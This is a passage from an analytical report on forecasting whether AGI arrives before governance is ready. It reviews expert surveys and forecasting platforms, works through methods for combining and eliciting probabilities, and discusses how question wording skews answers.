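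The shorter account also states that almost all the experts agreed that governments are failing to keep pace. The 5% figure does not establish this, because the other 95% includes people who chose the middle answer, and neither page gives their number. If 40% had chosen it, for example, only 55% would have predicted that institutions would lag.

The question also leaves open what institutions would have to keep pace with. CFR told respondents to think of frontier AI as a moving target and did not mention AGI. One respondent might expect regulators to fall behind AGI in 2032, and another might expect them to fall behind much weaker systems. Both would answer that institutions were lagging, but only the first would be predicting that AGI arrives before governance is ready.

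CFR asked one question that comes close to a resolution criterion for readiness. It asked how likely it was that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty would impose binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI and include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. CFR compared this with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a treaty would come close to passing the tests of existence, enforcement and, if the major powers joined, common rules. Neither of CFR's pages gives the answers. They report only that, if a binding framework emerges, more respondents expected an agreement between the United States and China to drive it than any other route.

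### Forecasts of single steps

Other forecasters have predicted particular events that would bring governance closer to readiness. These are easier to judge than readiness itself, but each covers only a small part of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The June 2026 directive did not count because the models had already been released.

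Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model. They took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in, and saw the EU's Article 93 powers as the earliest plausible means. Those who expected a later restriction thought companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

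A restriction would show that one government had the power to stop a release and was willing to use it, but not that it could do so every time or that other countries would follow. The absence of a restriction would not prove that governance was unready, because even an excellent regulator might have nothing to block if companies held back every dangerous model.

Metaculus forecasters gave quite different probabilities for two nearly identical questions about international action. In late 2024, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty by 2030, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance that both would be party to one by then. By about October 2025, the figures had fallen to 26% and 16%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

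| Event | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2035 | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 35% | 58% | Late 2024 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 20% | 30% | October 2024 |
| US and China sign such a treaty | 26% | 40% | About October 2025 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 16% | 25% | About October 2025 |

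The two questions differ legally. A country that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only after ratifying it, which may never happen. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. It is therefore reasonable to give the second event a lower probability, but few forecasters probably worked out carefully how much lower it should be. Only 26 people had answered the first question by October 2025, and 22 the second, so a few new forecasters could move either figure.

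Forecasters have been more hopeful about an international agency. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), a question that opened in October, is about whether an agency to oversee AI that could transform society will exist before 2030. In early 2025, the forecast from 69 people was 50%, with a range from 20% to 65%. An agency can open without much authority or the cooperation of both leading AI powers. The IAEA was founded in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new AI agency would meet the question's condition if it existed before 2030, even though it might take years to be able to enforce rules.

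The Metaculus forecasts all predate the American directive and the White House Accord, which could have moved them in either direction. The two events show that the US government is willing to act on AI, but it acted alone or with American companies, and the directive was aimed at foreigners.

### Whether the window is closing

The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, argues that governments must agree on rules before AGI exists. Most current rules are for AI with narrower abilities, whereas an AGI, as the project defines it, could act on its own and rewrite its own code. The project warns that if many governments and companies built such systems without regulation, the systems could interact and give rise to superintelligences that people could neither understand nor control. It would then be too late to correct a mistake. The project quotes the computer scientist Stuart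 Russell, who thinks that building AGI before solving its governance would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization".

*Future AI–AGI*, which the Millennium Project (2026) released on August 15, draws on interviews with 55 AI experts about 22 questions, reviews possible forms of national and international governance, and describes five ways that AGI governance could develop by 2035. The project says that the world is heading for the mistake that Russell describes. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which the project's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, said that there were already signs of superintelligence, and that the time for acting in advance was short and might be running out rapidly. But Glenn also saw progress towards a UN-brokered agreement and quiet moves towards one between the United States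 and China.

The project has given similar warnings for three years. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) said that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected and called for putting governance in place rapidly. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a notice of a book by Glenn, described a "narrow window". The warnings may all have been right, since a window can stay narrow for several years, but they can't be checked like forecasts because they give no closing date or probability.

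The Millennium Project's own survey suggests that time is not the only obstacle. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the results of this survey, a Real-Time Delphi that ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023. Participants could return as often as they liked to read others' comments and change their answers. The project's overview says 335 people assessed the proposals, but the report says 338 signed in and only 229 answered any questions.

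Participants rated the effectiveness of five models of global governance. The percentages show how many rated each model's effectiveness as high or very high:

- a body representing governments, companies and others, assisted by a system of narrow AIs: 51%
- a UN agency for AGI that shares some tasks with other international organisations: 47%
- decentralised AGI that nobody owns, developed by many organisations: 45%
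- internationally supervised computing centres that hold the most powerful AI chips: 42%
- a UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI: 41%.

The participants were judging how well these models would work, not how likely governments were to adopt them. Even so, only one model won a majority, and it was a narrow one. Some participants asked why a UN agency would succeed with AGI when the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. If their doubts are justified, governments could create the agency years before AGI and still not be ready. Most participants still thought some form of global governance would be necessary, with national licensing and enforcement.

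The opposing case is that governments can act quickly after a shock. In CFR's survey, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% expected it to have a minimal effect. Some LEAP panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules, so they doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

Respondents rated the effect of each of seven events, assuming it happened within three years. They didn't choose the most likely trigger, although CFR's shorter account calls an accident the "most likely trigger for change". About as many respondents thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent as thought an accident would. Their answers also concern only the direction of change. Governance could become more coherent after an accident and still be far from able to manage AGI.

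Metaculus forecasters were less confident about what a shock would achieve. In about October 2025, 34 of them gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Such a disaster would be far worse than most warning events, but the forecast suggests that a large shock does not guarantee an adequate response.

A shock also has to come early enough. LEAP's forecasts imply about a 31% chance by 2035 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The implied chance by 2031 is about 16%, because the panel gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. The panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, so its members would generally expect a warning event to come before AGI. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates for AGI has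 less reason to expect that.

### One survey about both AGI and institutions

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in November and December 2025 about both AGI and international institutions. About half were American citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Its *Global Foresight 2036* reports that 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". Because this figure is a share of respondents, it does not mean they gave AGI a 58% probability.

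Most respondents also expected international institutions to weaken over the same decade. For the UN, 71% expected less influence and only 6% expected more. For the UN Security Council, the figures were 58% and 9%. Respondents were a little more optimistic about cooperation on AI and other technologies. When asked which area would see the greatest increase in international cooperation, 20% chose technology governance, slightly more than the 19% who chose climate change.

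Because 58% and 71% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents expected both AGI and a weaker UN, provided that everyone answered both questions. The overlap could be as high as 58%. These people did not necessarily expect AGI to come before governance was ready, because the UN could lose influence while the United States and China reached their own agreement, which CFR's respondents thought was the most likely route to binding rules.

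## Combining the two forecasts into one probability

Anyone who has a forecast of when AGI will arrive and another of when governance will be ready can combine them into a probability that AGI comes first. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to account for how each date may affect the other.

### Adding up the periods

Start by dividing the future into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in it by the chance that governance is not yet ready at that point. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so adding the products gives the total:

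P(AGI first) = sum over all periods of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(governance is not yet ready)

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Period | AGI arrives | Governance not yet ready | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2045 | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Never | 10% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 56% |

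The "never" row adds nothing, because AGI can't come first if it never arrives. The third column already includes the possibility that governance is never ready, so that possibility doesn't need its own row. A forecaster who puts the chance of that at 20% can't enter a figure below 20% anywhere in the column.

Long periods cause a small problem because AGI and governance readiness could both arrive in the same period, such as 2036 to 2045, in either order. Using single years mostly avoids this, as does using the chance that governance is unready around the middle of each period.

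The calculation also assumes that the two dates are independent, which means that the chance that governance is unready in 2030 is the same whether or not AGI arrives that year. If it isn't, the third column should give the chance that governance is unready in each period if AGI arrives in that period. None of the main surveys collects these conditional forecasts.

### A model with constant yearly chances

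Many forecasters publish a median date but not a probability for every year. A simple model needs only the medians for AGI and for governance readiness. It assumes that each has a fixed yearly chance of arriving until it does. The median wait then works like a radioactive half-life. If the median wait for AGI is 5 years, the chance that it has arrived is 50% after 5 years, 75% after 10 and 87.5% after 15.

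Call the two constant rates *a* for AGI and *g* for governance. Whenever the first of the two events happens, the chance that it is AGI is *a* / (*a* + *g*), whatever the year. Each rate equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait. If mA is the median wait for AGI and mG the median wait for readiness, the 0.693 cancels out and leaves:

P(AGI first) = mG / (mA + mG)

Suppose the median wait for readiness is 15 years, an invented figure because the main surveys don't include one. If the median wait for AGI is 5 years, the chance that AGI comes first is 15/20, or 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2050 for LEAP's experts, which is a 24-year wait from 2026 and gives a chance of 15/39, or 38%. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their median wait is about a year and the chance is 15/16, or 94%.

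| Median wait for AGI | Readiness in 5 years | Readiness in 15 years | Readiness in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 years | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 24 years | 17% | 38% | 63% |

The time governance needs to get ready affects the probability least for people who expect AGI very soon. For them, the chance that AGI arrives first is above 80% even if governance needs only five years. For people who expect AGI around 2050, the chance ranges from 17% to 63% depending on how long governance needs, and nobody has good evidence about that.

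The 38% is a little too high, because the 2050 median is conditional on LEAP's panel recognising AGI before 2100. Multiplying 38% by the 80% chance of that happening gives 31%. This is slightly too low, since AGI could arrive after 2100 and still come before governance is ready. Using the unconditional median of about 2057 instead gives 15/46, or 33%.

A constant yearly chance of AGI arriving fits the LEAP forecast fairly well. With a median of 2050, it implies a 25% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2074, while the experts gave 2039 and 2065. A constant chance is less plausible for governance. Laws and treaties take years to prepare, so governance is much less likely to become ready next year than in a typical later year.

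Suppose instead that governance can't be ready for the first five years and then has a constant chance of becoming ready each year, with the overall median still at 15 years. If the median wait for AGI is 5 years, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives during those first five years. Otherwise, the median remaining wait is 5 years for AGI and 10 years for governance, so AGI arrives first two-thirds of the time. The total probability is 50% + (50% × 2/3), or 83%, compared with 75% in the simple model. A delay from slow legislation matters much less if AGI is further off. With a median wait of 24 years for AGI, it raises the probability by less than one percentage point.

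The formula also assumes that governance will be ready eventually. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments lose the ability to act and governance is never ready, and that otherwise the median wait is 15 years. With a 24-year wait for AGI, the chance that AGI arrives first rises from 38% to 20% + (80% × 38%), or about 51%.

### When the two dates are not independent

Suppose AI progress over the next five years is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in that time, and governance has a 10% chance of becoming ready because officials can't keep up. If it is slow, the chances are 10% for AGI and 30% for governance. For simplicity, assume that if both happen within the five years, governance is ready first.

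- **Fast world:** 80% × 90% = 72%
- **Slow world:** 10% × 70% = 7%
- **Average of the two:** 39.5%

A forecaster who averages each probability across the worlds before multiplying gets an answer that is too low, because AGI is more likely in the world where governance is less likely to be ready. The average chance of AGI is 45% and the average chance that governance is unready is 80%, so multiplying them gives 36%.

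Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. If fast progress frightens governments into acting, governance might have a 50% chance of being ready in the fast world and only a 10% chance in the slow one. The correct answer is then the average of 40% and 9%, which is 24.5%. Multiplying the average chance of AGI (45%) by the average chance that governance isn't ready (70%) gives 31.5%.

If the two worlds are equally likely, the size of the error is half the gap between the two chances of AGI times half the gap between the two chances of readiness. That is 35% × 10% = 3.5 percentage points in the first example and 35% × 20% = 7 points in the second. The error is zero if either chance is the same in both worlds.

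Dependence between the two events can also change the combined probability only within limits. If AGI has a 45% chance of arriving and governance has an 80% chance of being unready, the chance of both is at most 45% and at least 25%, because 45% and 80% add up to 25 points more than 100%. By comparison, if the median wait for AGI is 5 years, lengthening the median wait for readiness from 5 years to 40 raises the chance that AGI comes first from 50% to 89%. A forecaster with limited time should probably work on the readiness forecast first.

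### Fast progress and less time to adapt

The basic calculation already covers much of the LEAP panellists' concern that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. If AGI arrives in 2029 instead of 2040, governance has 11 fewer years to prepare, so it is less likely to be ready even if the two dates are independent. The dates are dependent only if fast progress also changes how ready governance is in a given year. Fast progress might do this by making rules obsolete before they take effect, or by weakening the governments that enforce them.

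LEAP offers some indirect evidence of weaker governments. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are classed as authoritarian, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected more backsliding argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. An authoritarian government can still regulate AI, so the forecast doesn't show that readiness would come later.

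The survey shows how forecasters could supply the numbers that the two-world calculation needs. Its panel made many forecasts, including those of catastrophe, twice, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress. But the institute reports only one median date for the first government restriction on a model's release. Separate dates for the two scenarios would show whether the panel expects rapid progress to make governments act sooner or to leave them unable to keep up.

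### Accidents, protests and war

Fast progress could lead to accidents that speed up governance. Most of CFR's respondents expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent. If powerful systems come into use sooner in a fast world, accidents are likely to happen sooner too, which would move the combined probability in the same direction as in the second two-world example.

An accident might also make AI easier to regulate by reducing the number of developers. Brandt and Segal report that more than 60% of respondents thought a serious accident, or the nationalisation of a leading AI company, would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands.

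Respondents were less sure about protests against AI. While 44% thought that protests would make governance more coherent, 35% expected little effect.

A conflict between the United States and China could affect both dates. In the survey, 53% thought it would fragment governance. Brandt and Segal add that open conflict would probably speed up AI development and put an agreement between the two countries out of reach. AGI would then come sooner and readiness later. A forecaster who makes the two forecasts separately might allow for conflict in each and still underestimate the chance that AGI comes first, because the two effects would occur together.

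A forecaster can't use any of these answers directly in the calculation, because they show only the direction of change. To account for accidents, the forecaster would need to estimate the chance of a serious accident before AGI, and the chance that governance will be ready both if one happens and if none does.

### Governance that delays AGI

Governments and companies could also slow AI down on purpose. A Swift Centre panel of expert forecasters estimated the chance that such deliberate "pacing" would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. It put the chance of a delay of at least a year at 19%, counting both government orders and voluntary restraint (reported by Oscar in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 8, 2026).

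The forecasters disagreed about longer delays. Their estimates of the chance that a delay would reach two years, if it lasted at least one, ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and whether the two countries would make a deal. Forecasters noted that one or two companies could slow down voluntarily, but that a slowdown across the industry might require government action, which is more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought American states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a long delay.

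Oscar then added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts for TED-AI, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. The average delay was about eight months and the median about four. Adding the delays made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

Delaying AGI by eight months has little effect on the chance that it comes first if governance is far from ready. With a 15-year wait for readiness, lengthening the wait for AGI from one year to one year and eight months lowers that chance from 94% to 90%. The delay would matter more if governments used it to prepare, and Oscar suggests that a short pause might give them time to legislate a longer one.

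Applying the same delays to every timeline also assumes that delays and timelines are independent, as Oscar acknowledges. The panel's answers cast some doubt on this. Four forecasters put the chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect advanced AI soonest. Oscar thinks short timelines make pacing more urgent but leave governments less time to pass laws, and expects the lack of time to matter more.

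If that is right, government-ordered slowdowns will mostly happen in worlds where AGI was already further off. Governance is also closer to ready in those worlds, because a government that can order a slowdown has some of the power it would need to manage AGI. A company that pauses voluntarily also delays AGI, but its pause doesn't show that a government has any of that power.

Oscar warns of a similar mistake in estimates of catastrophe. A forecaster might estimate the risk with and without major pacing and weight each figure by its probability. This method is sound, but the result will be too pessimistic if the forecaster assumes the world without pacing is an average one. Dangerous worlds are more likely to produce warning events that lead to pacing, so the worlds without it tend to be somewhat safer than average. The forecaster therefore has to consider what else would probably be true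 if nobody slowed down.

On this evidence, the direction of the overall error probably depends on the timescale. If AGI is one or two years away, an accident would leave little time to build new institutions, so lack of time would probably matter most. Over ten or fifteen years, governments would have time to respond to several accidents, so multiplying the averages could overstate the chance that AGI comes first.

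### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested conditional trees as a way to elicit links like these from experts. A conditional tree is a diagram that leads from earlier events to a final question, with a number on each link for how much the earlier event changes the probability of what follows. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with invented numbers for a disease. In the example, people known to be vaccinated are half as likely to be infected as people whose status is unknown, and learning that they have been exposed multiplies their probability of infection by 3.5.

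The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then proposed events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this probability. For each event, they gave a new probability assuming it had happened. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their extinction forecast if it did or didn't happen.

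McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. The same method could apply to whether AGI arrives before governance is ready. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI comes first, and a 30% chance that the United States and China sign an enforceable treaty by 2030. If the forecaster would lower the 60% to 45% with a treaty, they must raise it to about 66% without one, because the two figures, weighted by 30% and 70%, have to average 60%. Interviewers can use this check to catch inconsistent answers.

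Learning about the treaty would move this forecast by an average of nine percentage points, with a 30% chance of a 15-point move and a 70% chance of a move of about 6.4 points. An event with only a 1% chance of happening would move the forecast by an average of just one point, even if it would cut the forecast from 60% to 10%.

Nine of the 13 tree questions tested scored higher than all ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting platforms for comparison. Tree questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative on average. The best of the 13 was about whether AI would both cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It would resolve an average of 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, while a platform question about restrictions on computing power would resolve 0.13%. This suggests that forecasters would learn more about extinction risk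 from how governments respond to a disaster than from whether a particular rule exists. It is unknown whether the same is true of forecasting which comes first, AGI or governance readiness.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Eight people supplied the ratings and spent at most a minute on some forecasts. The experts were mostly very worried about AI and the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion. Forecasters may also change their minds less than they predicted, which McCaslin and colleagues hope to check when questions start to resolve in 2030. The interviews and question writing also took a lot of work, and the institute recommends fewer questions per interview.

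### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters break an outcome into a long list of necessary steps and multiply their probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten steps to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

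| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Inventing the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Making AGI learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it for less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Building cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Producing enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Avoiding derailment by human regulation | 70% |
| Avoiding a delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoiding derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoiding derailment by pandemics | 90% |
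| Avoiding derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The regulation step is a forecast about governance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that regulation would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, because they thought governments would be much more likely to act once computers could think and talk and were rapidly getting cheaper.

The usual objection to long chains is that they produce low numbers almost regardless of the subject. A forecaster who gives each step at most 80% can't get above 11% after ten steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2% chance of doing so, based on six stages with at most a 50% chance each.

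According to a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main mistake is to use absolute probabilities where conditional ones are needed. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it first seemed. Another mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it.

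Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both criticisms and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argue that their steps are general enough to cover the different routes to AGI, and that each probability is properly conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Without that condition, they would have put the chance of producing enough chips and electricity well below 46%. Similarly, they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because AGI would alarm governments.

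They add that 0.4% is less extreme than it seems, because transformative AGI occurs in only a few of many possible futures. They list 20 scenarios without it and two with it, which would suggest a starting probability of 9%. But they admit that someone else could list 20 scenarios with it and two without. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the forecaster divides them, so this argument gives little support to a low estimate.

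The defence works better against the general objection than against specific ones. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer, and there are too few documented cases to show that the method usually makes forecasts worse. But some of the ten probabilities seem inconsistent with each other. Much of the risk from war comes from a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If the world has greatly expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, it may depend less on Taiwan.

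The list also includes five kinds of event that could delay AGI but no surprises that could speed it up. The first five steps multiply to about 1%, so the world is almost certainly not on course for transformative AGI by 2043. Suppose three independent surprises, such as an investment boom or a wartime research programme, each had a 5% chance of putting it on course in time. The total would then rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. Even with a 1% chance each, the total would be about 3%.

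Early success would also change the probabilities of the later steps. If TED-AI arrived in 2028, the first two steps would presumably be complete, and replacing their probabilities of 60% and 40% with 100% raises the total to only 1.7%. But the 16% for running costs would need to rise too, because it assumes only that those steps succeed by 2043. If they succeeded 15 years early, engineers would have much longer to reduce the cost, with help from AI that could outperform the top experts.

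Breaking the arrival of AGI into a long chain of steps biases the estimate against AGI coming first, while doing the same for governance readiness biases it the other way.

Suppose governance must pass four tests to be ready by 2035 (existence, enforcement, pace and common rules), and has a 60% chance of passing each. Multiplying the four chances gives 13%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a shock that raises the chance of passing each test to 95%. For the overall chance of passing each test to stay at 60%, the chance without the shock must be about 51%. The chance of passing all four is then about 81% with the shock and 7% without it, for a weighted average of 22%. Multiplying the four 60% figures would therefore understate by about two-fifths the chance that governance is ready by 2035.

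## How the wording of a question changes the answer

People's forecasts depend on the wording of the question and the form in which they have to answer, as well as on what they believe. Calculations that combine forecasts ignore this and treat each one as a plain statement of belief. Besides the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, AI Impacts' surveys show gaps of decades for the same event when only the form of the answer changes.

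### Six answer formats

| Format | Example | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probability | How likely is AGI to arrive before governance is ready? | One number, which others can score later | When it would happen |
| Year for a given probability | By what year is AGI 50% likely? | A date, or a rough curve from several dates | A natural way to answer "never" |
| Probability for a given year | How likely is AGI by 2040? | The chance by a date that matters to a planner | The years in between, and everything after the last one |
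| Five-point scale | How well will regulators keep pace? | A quick sense of direction and strength | A number to calculate with, unless each point has a range |
| Slider | How coherent will governance be, from 0 to 100? | Finer differences of opinion | A probability, or an agreed meaning for each position |
| 100 points spread over outcomes | How likely are "AGI first", "governance first" and "neither by 2045"? | Probabilities that add up | Any outcome missing from the list |

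People who have to name a year can't easily say that something will never happen. In 2023, some of Grace and colleagues' respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. This didn't distort their results because they fitted curves to the answers, but it would have badly distorted a simple average. Less extreme late answers can also distort an average. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, 377 members of the public answered one question with a year, and their median was 2050 while their mean was 2118. Another 385 answered the matching question with a percentage, and their median (40%) and mean (44%) were close together.

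The wording of the question matters for governance readiness because governance may never be ready. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that it never will be can name a year by which readiness is 50% likely, but not a year by which it is 90% likely.

Asking for probabilities by fixed years avoids this difficulty, but some people then give inconsistent answers. An event can't be less likely to happen within 20 years than within 10, yet 196 of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave probabilities that fell over time. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers as errors.

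A five-point scale is easier to fill in, but people may not mean the same thing by its words. In one question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), "unlikely" covered 21–40% and "quite unlikely" covered anything lower. In a question from the 2023 survey, "unlikely" covered 10–40%. Someone who put the chance at 15% would have had to answer "quite unlikely" in the first survey and "unlikely" in the second. CFR's scale for whether institutions will keep pace had no percentages, so nobody can turn "mostly lagging" into a probability. Positions on its slider for coherent governance can't be turned into probabilities either.

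Asking people to spread 100 points over a list of outcomes forces them to be consistent, since they can only raise the probability of one outcome by lowering that of another. AI Impacts used this format for the long-run effects of advanced AI, with five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". When a group's answers are combined, the medians may not add up to 100. For example, if three people divide their points between three outcomes as 70/30/0, 30/0/70 and 0/70/30, the median for each outcome is 30, so the medians add up to only 90. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on LEAP, uses averages for such questions because they always add up to 100.

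### A share of experts is not a probability

"5% of experts expect X" and "X has a 5% chance" sound alike but can describe very different opinions. If 100 experts all give X a 40% chance, none of them thinks X is more likely than not, so 0% of them expect it. If five of them then raise their estimate to 60%, 5% of the experts expect X, but the average estimate is 41%.

Treating the share of experts who expect an event as the event's probability can make the event seem too likely. If 60 of 100 experts give an event a 55% chance and the other 40 give it no chance, 60% of the experts expect it, but the average probability is 33%.

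Murphy and colleagues reported that 23% of experts expected AI to "saturate" FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. According to a footnote, this is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%. It excludes an expert who gave saturation a 45% chance. Elsewhere in the report, they also gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, so a reader who skims it could confuse the two figures.

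Surveys about catastrophe can mislead in the same way. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. The median probability was 5% and the mean was 9%. A headline that used only the 38% would make the profession seem much more pessimistic.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2016, AI Impacts randomly split machine-learning researchers into two groups and asked them in different ways when high-level machine intelligence would exist. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their median answer for 50% was 40 years. The other group estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answer for 40 years was only 30%.

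The figure of 40 years was a typing error. The other questions were about 50 years, but AI Impacts kept the error in later surveys so that results would remain comparable. The error also happens to make the 2016 comparison exact.

The same thing happened with most of the tasks and occupations in the survey, and when AI Impacts earlier tested the questions on online workers. The gap was small for changes that seemed close. For example, researchers in both groups gave a 50% chance that AI could replace truck drivers within 10 years. When asked about their own job, AI researcher, those who named a year gave a 50% chance within 50 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 10%.

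Nobody has established why the wording changes the answer. Asking for a year may encourage people to assume that the event will happen and think only about when, while asking for a probability may bring to mind the ways it could fail to happen.

The pattern was just as clear in 2023. Respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point at 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in the average that produced the published date of 2047.

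Averaging the dates from the two question formats is a reasonable compromise, but it removes the error only if the formats are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. The choice of date affects the estimated chance that AGI arrives before governance is ready. If each event has a constant yearly chance and the median wait for governance readiness is 15 years, AGI has a 47% chance of coming first when its median wait is 17 years and a 31% chance when it is 34 years.

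Changes in forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the forecast dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the more cautious format gave 34 years, which was less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers' expectations had therefore moved, whichever format is better. Sarma and colleagues see a similar advantage in LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly and so may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

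### LEAP's scenario question

Some outcomes are too vague to settle by looking up a fact. One solution is a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel will later say. In LEAP's first survey, panellists read long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

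LEAP panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. In the November 10, 2025 version of the report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chances that each scenario would be the closest to reality. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

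In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote in 2020 did not mean that he had a 55% chance of becoming president.

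Another forum writer, titotal, then showed that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to decide that progress was rapid?
- What share of the panel will say that progress was rapid?

The survey was about the share of the panel, but a footnote described the results as the chance of a panel decision, and the main text treated them as the chance of rapid progress.

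The answers to these questions differ because panels make mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks the panel will judge correctly nine times in ten, whatever happens. The panel can then say "rapid" in two ways:

- **Progress is rapid and the panel recognises it:** 10% × 90% = 9%
- **Progress is not rapid but the panel thinks it was:** 90% × 10% = 9%

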